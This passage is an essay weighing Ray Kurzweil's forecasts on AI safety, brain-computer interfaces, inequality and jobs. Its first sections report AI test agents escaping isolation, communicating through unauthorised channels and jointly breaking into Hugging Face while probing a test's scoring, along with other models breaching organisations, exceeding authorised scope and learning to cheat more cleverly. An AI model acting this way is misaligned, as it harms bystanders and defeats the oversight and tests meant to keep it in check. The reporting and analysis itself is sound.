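In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running programs and using websites. Rafizadeh's *AI* describes OpenAI's disclosure that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels.

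METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

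Customers could not have prevented this by refusing to buy the product, because the agents were still being tested. Hugging Face was a bystander. Economists call such harm an externality. It falls on someone outside the transaction, so neither buyer nor seller has to take it into account. The developer can still suffer in the market later, but only after someone has been harmed.

It is also worrying that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own test. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

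Kurzweil could reasonably say that this is how learning in small steps is supposed to work. The agents did limited damage, the incident became widely known, and OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some of its training. It was the kind of minor failure that Shah expects to come before a disastrous one. Whether the incident makes people safer depends on whether developers can now fix the underlying fault.

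Paul Christiano doubts that they can do so yet. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He also helped develop the research on eliciting latent knowledge that Kurzweil calls promising. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training rewards high scores and produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which would make minor failures rarer without reducing the danger.

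The agents' behaviour also bears on the dispute about values. It doesn't look like the result of a mind picked at random, so Goertzel is right about that. The agents seem to have pursued something close to what their training rewarded, which was doing well on tests. But this wasn't what their developers wanted, and it wasn't compassion. Commercial competition may have made the problem worse, since companies advertise their models' test scores.

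Christiano says the break-in followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim for complete control. Those are large differences, and one could just as well describe the incident as an unusually elaborate case of cheating on a test. The incident still shows that hundreds of agents can work together for days against their developer's wishes, which many people would have considered far-fetched a few years earlier.

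He judges the chance of an AI takeover to be roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they will do better. Rafizadeh cautions that the most extreme scenarios remain speculative, and that there is no evidence that a superintelligent AI has developed such ambitions.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during evaluations that had been set up wrongly, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). *Is This the Singularity?* cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents include hacking an Australian government website and stealing data from private companies.

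The total is hard to interpret because it could include many trivial cases, and AI agents carry out so many tasks that even a low failure rate would produce a large number. But developers have plenty of minor failures to learn from, so a lack of warnings is no longer a good excuse.

### The model OpenAI held back

A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 fits Kurzweil's argument better. The company had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. According to Reuters (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), it dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

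Few businesses would want an agent that does things they haven't authorised, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as an ethical one to hold the model back. Kurzweil has this kind of incentive in mind. A developer that expects customers to reject a faulty system can withhold it before it hurts anyone outside the company.

It is only one case, though, and it came after months of alarming news about AI agents. OpenAI may have been thinking of regulators and lawsuits at least as much as customers. A competitor with less to lose might have released a similar model. The decision also depended on the tests revealing the model's fault. If Christiano is right that some models learn to cheat more cleverly, a future model could pass the same tests without being any safer.

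Withholding a model also doesn't remove the danger of training and testing it. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during a training run on September 20. An agent can do more harm in a more realistic test, but developers can't easily solve this by cutting every agent off from the outside world. Goertzel finds that his agents are much less interesting when he isolates them with limited data, because much of their value comes from looking things up online.

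Kurzweil's argument about institutions is therefore more relevant to loss of control than it first appears. A law can require a company to secure its tests and report incidents before it sells anything, even though it can't make an AI share human values. In 2024 Kurzweil was encouraged by the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritise safe AI development, and by the European Union's AI Act. He expected mistakes in early regulation and thought the key question was how fast policymakers could learn.

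So far they have been slow. Kurzweil credited President Biden's executive order with putting two of the Asilomar principles into practice, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is only a few months before 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI.

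Some people inside the industry no longer trust the market to produce safe AI either. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He thinks a good outcome is possible but will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

### Many AI systems instead of one

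Distributing AI widely might help with loss of control if the systems could keep each other in check. Craig Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur (not the Kaplan quoted above), has a plan of this kind. He puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10 percent. He told Shapira in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* that he wants to give millions of people a personal superintelligence. He believes this would bring the risk below 1 percent, and that networks in which these systems check each other's work faster than people can think would then bring it below 0.01 percent.

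Going from 10 percent to 0.01 percent means making the risk a thousand times smaller. Independent checks could in theory do that. If three systems each catch nine out of ten dangerous plans, the share that gets past all of them is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. But if the three systems have the same blind spot, one plan in ten still gets through. Systems that companies train in similar ways on similar data are likely to share many of their faults. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents helped each other with the attack. They came from a single developer and were working on the same kind of test, so this doesn't prove that independent systems would do the same, but it shows that having many agents is not enough.

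Shapira objected to Kaplan that one aggressive AI might defeat any number of peaceful ones. He compared it to Caesar among systems too relaxed to want an empire. The peaceful systems would have to notice the aggressor in time and be willing to fight it. Goertzel expects superintelligent systems to cooperate because they can solve more problems together, but accepts that a network of them could be malevolent.

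Distributing AI can mean letting people use it or giving them control of it. The billion or two people whom Kurzweil had in mind in 2014 could use AI on their phones, but much of it ran on the servers of a few companies, which could change it or switch it off. A developer gives others control by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. The developer then can't withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous fault, so releasing a faulty model comes much closer to the nonrecoverable kind of mistake that Yudkowsky warned about.

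## Merging with machines as a safety plan

Kurzweil thinks people need not fear that AI will displace them, because they will become part of it. Most plans for keeping control of AI instead treat people and machines as separate, with people supervising machines more intelligent than they are. Kurzweil doesn't present merging with AI as a complete safety plan, but much of his optimism depends on it. His claim that AI will reflect human values because it will be us is more convincing if people and AI are literally parts of the same mind.

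### From an implant to most of the mind

The argument for merging starts from the difference in growth rates between human and machine computation. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that all human brains together perform about $10^{26}$ calculations per second and that this figure would be about the same in fifty years. Machines had a millionth of that capacity, but it was growing exponentially, and he expected it to overtake human capacity around 2030.

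His next step is to put machine intelligence inside the brain. He imagined nanobots entering through the capillaries and working with neurons in billions of places. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the nonbiological part of our intelligence would predominate in the 2030s, because it would double in capability every year while the biological part stayed the same. In the 2024 *TIME* essay, he predicts that brain-computer interfaces will take part in our decisions from the 2030s and that our thinking will become "largely nonbiological" by the end of that decade.

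Suppose the added part starts with 1 percent of the brain's capacity and doubles every year. If the brain's capacity is 1, the added part overtakes it when

$$0.01 \times 2^{t} = 1, \qquad t = \log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

| Years after connection | Capacity of the added part (brain = 1) | Share of the whole mind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 7 | 1.28 | 56% |
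| 10 | 10.24 | 91% |

The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, makes the same point with a parable in which lily pads cover less than 1 percent of a lake and then, seven doublings later, all of it. Someone who connected in 2030 would be mostly machine by 2037, which fits Kurzweil's schedule. If capacity doubled every sixteen months, as he now estimates for computing, the change would take almost nine years, so someone who connected in 2035 would be mostly machine around 2044.

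The calculation is about computing capacity, not the share of decisions. A spreadsheet does nearly all the arithmetic in an accountant's office but makes none of the decisions. A small device in the right part of the brain, however, might influence many decisions.

Kurzweil acknowledges the difficulty in the *TIME* essay, asking where human decision-making will be when our thoughts largely use nonbiological systems. He doesn't answer the question, and then says that people should stop relying on the "unstable distinction" between humans and AI and work on making AI safe.

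He came closer to an answer in November 2026. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements, he says that AI "did not come from Mars". He says that people created it and that it is a way of expanding who they are, and he calls such expansion "the definition of humans". By this definition, a merged person is human however little the original brain contributes. But the definition doesn't establish whose wishes the combined mind would act on.

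### Brain-computer interfaces in 2026

Today's experimental interfaces are mostly for people with paralysis. Neuralink, a company Elon Musk co-founded, puts an implant in the skull and uses a robot to insert flexible electrode threads into the brain. Software then translates activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement, into commands for a computer or a robotic arm.

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to a company report summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). On November 25, 2026, the company put the number at more than 30 and announced that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial is for people with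 ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) points out that regulators have approved the trial, not the implant.

Neuralink and its competitor Synchron report good safety results so far, though from few patients. Neuralink says it has had no serious adverse events related to its device. Synchron reported none among six participants after twelve months, according to Healio's *No serious adverse events reported with Synchron brain-computer interface at 12 months* (2024).

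Researchers measure the speed of these interfaces in bits per second. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 equally likely options. An able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, and one Neuralink participant exceeded 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which draws on the same company report.

Three patients in a 2017 Stanford University study reached 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports 9.51 bits per second for Neuralink's first patient in July 2024, when only about 15 percent of his electrodes were working. The table compares these rates with what yearly doubling would have produced.

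| Year | Reported rate (bits per second) | Rate if it had doubled yearly since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 9.51 | about 470 |
| 2026 | just over 10 | about 1,900 |

These figures imply a doubling about every six years, although they come from different devices and tests. Typing is still fairly slow. Neuralink says participants have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes another implant that let the faster of two participants type 22 words a minute, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong.

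The user, rather than the device, may limit how much information a brain implant can convey per second. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, cites an estimate by the researchers Zheng and Meister that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. Better hardware can't make a cursor convey more than its user wants to express. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but on a benchmark the company introduced. That benchmark measures how much information the device can transfer, not how quickly a patient can make choices.

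All these devices carry out what a patient has already decided to do. Kurzweil's argument requires an interface that helps a person decide, and nobody has built one.

### The years before anyone merges

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the interfaces at some point in the 2030s, so people could live with human-level AI for one to ten years before anyone merges with it. According to Penguin's description of the 2024 book, AI will become superintelligent during the 2030s. Even someone who connected in 2030 might still have a mostly biological mind when that happened. Kurzweil writes in the book that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt", but by his own dates the enhancement arrives after the AI that people have to adapt to.

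AI might shorten the wait by designing better interfaces. But people would then have to trust an AI they had not merged with to design a device for their brains. The implants would also need clinical trials, which accounted for much of the development time of the COVID-19 vaccines.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery. Oreskovic (2026) explains in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles, which could read the activity of neurons or stimulate them. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Oreskovic thinks the technology is years away from leaving the laboratory, if it ever does.

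Avoiding surgery would matter a great deal for Kurzweil's schedule. If the number of people with Neuralink implants started at 30 and doubled every year, it would not reach 1 percent of the world's population until about 2048.

Merging would do little to protect people who could not or chose not to connect. In 2001 Kurzweil expected serving them to take only a tiny fraction of the machines' mental output. These people would have to rely on AI being benevolent, just as they would if nobody had merged.

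### Who would be in charge

Suppose the interfaces arrive on time and a person has an added part with ten times the capacity of their brain. If the brain can express only 10 bits per second, it produces 576,000 bits in sixteen waking hours, which is 72 kilobytes, or about 12,000 words of plain text. At that rate, the brain could give the added part some general instructions but could not direct most of what that part did.

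Kurzweil could reply that the estimate is about behaviour, and that an interface connected to billions of places in the brain would pick up thoughts before they became words or movements. This would help if the mouth and hands were what slowed people down. But Paradromics also reports that people can consciously process only about one thing at a time, so a better connection would not necessarily let them make decisions faster.

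A person could be slower than the machine part of their mind and still control it, just as the owner of a shipping company can decide where its ships go without steering them. But the owner has control only if the captains follow instructions and the owner can find out when they don't. The machine part would likewise have to pursue the person's goals, even when the person couldn't check what it was doing.

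Merging therefore still requires engineers to align AI with human wishes, because a misaligned system would have direct access to the brain. If they can align it, people can also be safe with AI that stays outside their heads.

Merging might still help people supervise other AI systems. Kurzweil wrote that even the best Go player would not entirely grasp a superhuman program's strategy, unless that player had a "cybernetic enhancement". Enhanced people might be able to check decisions that nobody else could follow. This is a better reason to merge than a definition of humanity, but the supervisors would judge the AI through their implants, so a fault in the implants could hide a fault in the AI.

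### Whether the person would survive

Merging with machines also fails as a plan to save people from displacement if they don't survive the merger. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, thinks they might not. In an article that Fortune quotes, she argues that even if microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and leave the person conscious, the person who remains after too many changes "may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

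Kurzweil could reply with his view of identity. In 2001 he pointed out that the body constantly replaces its atoms and many of its cells, so he was not made of the same matter as a year earlier. He concluded that a person is a pattern that persists while its matter changes, like the pattern water makes as it flows past a rock in a stream.

This is a good answer to the objection that a person can't be made of silicon. If a chip did exactly what a group of neurons had done, the pattern would continue. But Schneider worries about radical enhancement, which deliberately changes the pattern. After ten years of yearly doubling, the added part would make up 91 percent of the mind. The original pattern might still be there, but as a small part of a very different one.

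Kurzweil could point out that a child's mind also changes enormously on the way to adulthood, and we don't think the child has died. Perhaps a person survives any change that is gradual enough and preserves their memories. He said that the pattern "evolves slowly", but a mind that went from 1 percent to 91 percent machine in ten years would be changing very fast. Schneider's position also has a difficulty, which is saying how many changes are too many.

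Copies are a harder case for the pattern view. In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots to scan the brain from inside, so that people could back it up and recreate it in a more capable form. If the original person were still alive, two people would start with the same pattern but soon have different experiences. A gradual merger avoids this problem because it never creates a second person. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that he expects realistic simulations of particular people, based on their messages, photographs and videos, towards the end of this decade. He calls such a copy "You 2".

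A clinical trial could not show whether the patient survives in Schneider's sense. A merged person would remember their earlier life and sincerely say they had survived, even if Schneider were right that they had not. Kurzweil said in 2001 that there is no scientific test for whether something is conscious.

### Misuse and outside control

Even if people survived the merger and stayed in charge, some of them would use their new abilities to do harm. Kurzweil accepts this and again proposes distributing the powers of AI widely. That might help defenders keep up, if they could afford the same enhancements, but it would also enable more attackers to design a dangerous virus.

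Someone who controlled other people's interfaces could also do harm, especially if the devices could stimulate the brain as well as read it. Cochlear implants and implants for Parkinson's disease already stimulate nerve cells, but for narrow medical purposes. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, in which neurons grown outside the body are placed on the surface of the cortex and grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read these neurons, and light would stimulate them. Neuralink received the patent on November 17, 2026, but the patent doesn't show that the design works in people.

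| Interface | What an attacker might do | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's present implant | Spy on a patient's commands or change them | More than 30 people |
| Subsense's nanoparticles | Stimulate chosen parts of the brain | Experiments on mice |
| Neuralink's transplanted neurons | Send signals into the cortex | Patent |
| Kurzweil's nanobots | Replace what a person sees and hears | Forecast |

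Kurzweil's nanobots would give an attacker the most power. In his 2001 description of virtual reality, they block the signals from a person's real senses and replace them with artificial ones. He had entertainment and business meetings in mind, but an attacker could use the same ability to deceive someone. The victim could not easily discover the deception by looking around, because the nanobots would also control what the victim saw.

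In 2005 Kurzweil cited, as a sign of progress, that patients could already download new software to their neural implants from outside the body. This lets doctors improve an implant without another operation, but it could also let an attacker change what the implant does, unless the designers had secured the connection well.

The company that runs the service could also be dangerous, because it could switch off the added part of a customer's mind if that part ran on its servers. In the worked example, disconnection after ten years would remove 91 percent of the customer's mental capacity, so they could hardly refuse a price increase or new rules. A government that controlled the company would have the same power over all its customers.

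Kurzweil expects people to develop countermeasures against mind control by nanobots. They would have to do so before the technology spread, because people whose thoughts were already controlled might never decide to resist.

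## Inequality, lost jobs and concentrated power

A company or government that controlled people's brain implants would be an extreme case of the older worry that the gains from new technology will go to people who are already rich and powerful. Kurzweil takes this worry much less seriously than engineered viruses or hostile AI. He expects falling prices to close the gap between rich and poor, new jobs and a guaranteed income to support displaced workers, and the internet to keep tyrants from staying in power for long.

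### The reply to Lanier

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, raised the objection about wealth in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000. He accepted that everyone might get richer, but if the richest gained fastest, the gap would keep widening, and he thought computing could make it astonishingly large. So far, rich and poor people have had much the same bodies. He feared that within a few decades the richest might buy extra intelligence for their children and near-immortality for themselves, and become in effect a different species.

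Lanier thought the price of immortality would depend on software. Hardware kept getting cheaper, but programs were still unreliable and expensive to fix. He expected biotechnology to have the same trouble, because designing and checking a change to someone's DNA would remain very hard even if anyone could make the change. In that case only the super-rich could afford to live for centuries. If software became good, immortality would be cheap, but so would the biological weapons that Bill Joy feared. Lanier therefore saw bad software as humanity's best protection against extinction, even though it would mean a century that favored the very rich.

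Kurzweil first answered this concern in one paragraph of *One Half an Argument* (Edge, 2001). He said that inequality of this kind would be nothing new and that all these technologies quickly become almost free. His example was the web, where people could already read a huge amount of good information at no cost. He granted that few people worldwide had access, but said the web was still in its infancy.

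In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added that information technologies were taking less and less time to become good and cheap. He gave the example of mobile phones, which in a mid-1990s film showed that a character was rich or powerful. Ten years later, they were common in parts of rural China where most people had recently farmed by hand. He estimated the lag between the first users and nearly everyone else at ten years, and expected it to shrink to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

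He cited AIDS drugs as evidence. They had once worked poorly and cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year, but by 2005 they worked reasonably well and cost close to $100 in poor countries. He also cited World Bank figures showing that developing economies were growing by over 6 percent a year, compared with 4 percent for the whole world, and that extreme poverty in East Asia and the Pacific had fallen by 43 percent since 1990. The economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin had found that all eight measures of inequality he examined among the world's people had declined over 25 years.

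Kurzweil called the divide "a critical issue" and said there was always more that people could and should do about it. He thought it tragic that rich countries had been so slow to share AIDS drugs with Africa, because millions of people had died as a result.

### How far behind a latecomer falls

A shorter wait sounds like a smaller disadvantage, but that depends on how much the technology improves during the wait. If the lag is $L$ and the technology doubles in power every $D$ years, the first users are ahead by a factor of

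$$2^{L/D}$$

The table applies this to Kurzweil's three lags, using 2.5 years for the last one.

| Lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every sixteen months | Doubling time shrinks along with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,024 | 181 | 1,024 (doubling every 12 months) |
| 5 years | 32 | 13 | 1,024 (doubling every 6 months) |
| 2.5 years | about 6 | about 4 | 1,024 (doubling every 3 months) |

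If the doubling time is fixed, Kurzweil is right that latecomers catch up a great deal. But he also believes that the doubling time shrinks. If it shrank as fast as the lag, latecomers in 2025 would be as far behind as latecomers in 2005, because they would wait a quarter as long for technology that was improving four times as fast.

Kurzweil's own figures for computing fall between these cases. He estimated that the doubling time fell from three years to one over most of the twentieth century. That is much slower than halving every decade, so the gap would still narrow. His newer figure of sixteen months would narrow it further. On this measure, poor people do best when Kurzweil's law is least accurate.

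Whether a factor of six matters depends on what people are doing. Someone whose phone is six times slower than the newest model can still send messages and look things up. But in a competition, a small lead can be decisive. Financial firms, for example, pay a lot to trade a few thousandths of a second sooner than their rivals. A person who gets rich during a short head start can also buy land and companies, and still own them after everyone else has the same technology.

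Kurzweil himself gives an example of this without treating it as a problem. He expects a public debate about whether people should enhance their intelligence, and says the winner is easy to predict because enhanced people will be far better debaters. If so, the first people to get the technology would also decide the rules for it, even if the rest got the same enhancement three years later.

### What has become cheap

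The lag has not shrunk for internet access in the poorest countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world, were online. The share was 94 percent in high-income countries and 23 percent in low-income ones. Rich countries passed 23 percent around 2000, so the poorest are roughly 25 years behind.

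Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. Many cannot afford a phone or cannot read well enough to use one, and some have no reliable electricity. The price of moving information has collapsed, as Kurzweil predicted, but the other things people need in order to benefit have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

AI supports him much better, at least for people who are already online. OpenAI made ChatGPT free from its launch in November 2022, so rich and poor users could get it at almost the same time. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to seven cents per million tokens (words or parts of words) in about two years. The price fell more than 280-fold, halving about every three months.

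The cost of a completed task is a better measure than the price of a token, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If tokens become ten times cheaper and a model uses twenty times as many, the answer costs twice as much. The cost per task has also fallen very fast. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at an estimated $4,500 per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98 percent at 52 cents per task, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Developers had worked hard on these puzzles, so the cost of other kinds of work has probably fallen less.

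Ordinary computers can also soon run good models. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run a model as capable as the best in the world six to twelve months earlier. Kurzweil had predicted a lag of two to three years. But $2,500 is more than many people in poor countries earn in a year.

Medicine fits the pattern least. Kurzweil wrote that drugs are essentially an information technology whose price-performance doubles every year. But *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Reading a genome has become extremely cheap, yet Casgevy, the first approved treatment to use CRISPR gene editing, has a US list price of $2.2 million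 per patient. Lanier seems to have been right that knowing how to edit DNA would not make safe treatments cheap to produce.

The AIDS drugs did become cheap, but mainly because of competition, activists and governments willing to get round patents, rather than improving technology. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered generic versions of the patented drugs for $350 a year. If the price had halved every year, it would have taken about five years to fall that far. This supports Kurzweil's concession more than his argument, since people would have waited longer without those companies, activists and governments, and a dying patient can't wait even two or three years.

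### Income and ownership

Lanier's objection would stand even if everyone had cheap access. Kurzweil says brain enhancements will be no more of a luxury for the rich than search engines are. Search engines are free, and the poorest user gets much the same results as a billionaire. But Google handles about nine in ten searches, and the profits go to its shareholders, who are few compared with its users.

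Falling prices also don't stop fortunes from growing apart. Suppose the wealth of the richest grows by 5 percent a year and everyone else's by 2 percent. After 50 years the ratio between them has grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.02}\right)^{50} \approx 4.3$$

Everyone in this example is more than twice as rich as before. Kurzweil could reasonably say that this matters most, especially to people who used to go hungry. According to the Cato Institute review, he credits his law in the 2024 book with helping to halve the share of people in extreme poverty between 1998 and 2018. A family that escapes extreme poverty gains more from that than it loses from the existence of a distant billionaire.

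But Sala-i-Martin's findings don't answer Lanier's objection. World inequality fell largely because hundreds of millions of people in China and other Asian countries became less poor. That can happen even while the rich get further ahead of everyone else within each country. Lanier was worried about a few extremely rich people, who barely affect measures that cover billions. The *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much wealth as the poorer half of humanity, and that their share of the world's wealth has risen from almost 4 percent in 1995 to more than 6 percent.

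Kurzweil makes a better argument in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he calls the impression of rising inequality and stagnant wages "misleading" because it overlooks the enormous value people get from social media. Free services do have great value that income figures leave out. When Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up search engines for a year, the median answer was about $17,500. But people can't pay rent with that value, and it doesn't give them more bargaining power, since their employers can use the same search engines.

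In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that technology doesn't enrich workers automatically. They criticise what they call the productivity bandwagon, the idea that when workers produce more, employers will want more of them and competition will push up their wages.

The first weak point is that employers hire based on what one more worker would add, not on what the average worker produces. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 shirts a day, and new machines let ten people make the same number. Each worker now makes 100 shirts instead of ten. But if the machines do nearly everything, an eleventh worker may add almost nothing, so the factory has no reason to hire one. If the machines instead helped each person do new kinds of work, another worker would be worth hiring.

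Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, made the American South one of the richest cotton exporters in the world in the early nineteenth century. Slave owners expanded slavery to grow more cotton, and the enslaved people who picked it got none of the gain. In Britain's early factories, wages rose very little for decades while output grew. They rose much more after the middle of the century, when new industries needed more workers and those workers organised.

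Kurzweil could point out that wages did rise in the end and that nobody would now go back to 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson agree, but they object to the idea that the rise was inevitable, and they think people can steer technology towards machines that help workers. Their examples make Kurzweil's market argument weaker for wages than for phones, because a phone company makes more money by selling to poorer customers, while a factory owner doesn't by paying higher wages to people he could replace.

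### Jobs and a guaranteed income

In 2024 Kurzweil took the loss of jobs more seriously than the gap between rich and poor. He cited a 2023 report by McKinsey, a consulting firm, which found that 63 percent of working time in developed economies is spent on tasks that existing technology could automate. The Cato review says he thinks half of that time could be automated by 2030 if companies adopt AI quickly, whereas McKinsey expected this to take until 2045. Half would be nearly a third of all working time. He accepts that many people would lose their jobs and not be able to retrain in time.

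He expects AI to create other jobs, as earlier inventions did. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes several ways this happens in its review of a book on automation and jobs by Autor, Mindell and Reynolds. When a machine takes over part of a job, the worker can get more done in the remaining part. Higher productivity also raises incomes, and as people spend more on other goods and services, the producers hire more staff. And new technology creates kinds of work that nobody did before.

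All of these depend on there being some work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Kurzweil expects AI to match people at every intellectual task by 2029. If it does, it could do most of the new jobs too. Earlier machines could do only some tasks and created work for people who could do the others, so they are a poor guide to the effects of machines that can do nearly all of them. People might still prefer a human nurse or priest, but it is hard to see everyone making a living that way.

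Kurzweil's remedy for people without jobs is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, working or not. Axios's *Ray Kurzweil: Universal Basic Income will arrive in the 2030s* (2018) reports that he predicted at the 2018 TED conference that it would be common in developed countries by the early 2030s and everywhere by the end of that decade. He said people could "live very well on that". *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil review* reports that his 2024 book keeps the same dates.

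Paying about 267 million American adults $1,000 a month each would cost $3.2 trillion a year. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in total in 2025. According to Axios, when someone asked Kurzweil in 2018 how governments with large deficits could afford a basic income, he replied that massive deflation would make goods much cheaper. If prices fell far enough, even a small payment would buy a comfortable life.

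This could work for things that machines can make in any quantity, but it works badly for land. If everyone had more money left over after buying cheap food and clothes, they would compete for the same houses in the same cities and push up the rent. A basic income would then go partly to landlords, who are mostly richer than their tenants.

Kurzweil argues that American spending on the social safety net has grown decade after decade under both parties. The reviewer finds this fairly convincing. But much of that money goes to retired people, who have paid taxes for decades and vote in large numbers. Help for working-age adults has moved away from what Kurzweil predicts. In 1996 Congress put time limits and work requirements on cash aid for poor families, and a law that President Trump signed in July 2025 will require many adults to work, study or volunteer to keep their public health insurance.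 Voters might feel differently if they expected to lose their own jobs, but no such trend has begun.

Kurzweil concedes that an income would not replace the sense of purpose people get from work, but he is cheerful about the jobs technology has already changed. The New Republic quotes his view that gig work, in which people take short jobs through an app, gives them more flexibility and leisure than their earlier options, and that many older people enjoy working. The reviewer points instead to exhausted workers in Amazon warehouses. Both descriptions fit some workers, but Kurzweil's is much more likely to fit those who could choose another job.

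### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026 AI had not caused the mass unemployment that Kurzweil's fast schedule might suggest, though job prospects for young people in some occupations seemed to be getting worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), economists at Stanford, report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had found a similar gap of 13 percent in American payroll records.

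The 19 percent gap compares employment in two groups, so it isn't the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers. If employment grows to 110 in the comparison group and falls to 89 in the exposed group, the exposed group is 19 percent behind but has shrunk by only 11 percent. Companies can also shrink a group by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

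AI may not be the whole cause either, and remote work is one alternative explanation. Programmers and customer service staff are highly exposed to AI, but they can also do much of their work from home. If managers find it hard to train beginners they rarely meet, they might hire fewer of them in many of the same occupations. Economists could separate the two explanations by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do from home but differ in how much of the work AI can do.

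Wu looked at unemployment among graduates and found no spike. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because graduates who can't find work as programmers may take jobs in shops or go back to university, and neither group counts as unemployed. But a collapse in demand for educated young people should eventually appear in the unemployment rate, and so far it hasn't.

The evidence fits McKinsey's slower schedule better than Kurzweil's. But it is a limited basis for predicting what will happen if AI becomes able to do whole jobs, since employers have had only a few years to reorganise around systems that still need a lot of supervision. Beginners would plausibly be the first to suffer, because they do the routine parts of a job while they learn the rest. Companies that stop hiring them could also run short of experienced people later.

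### Whether communication prevents tyranny

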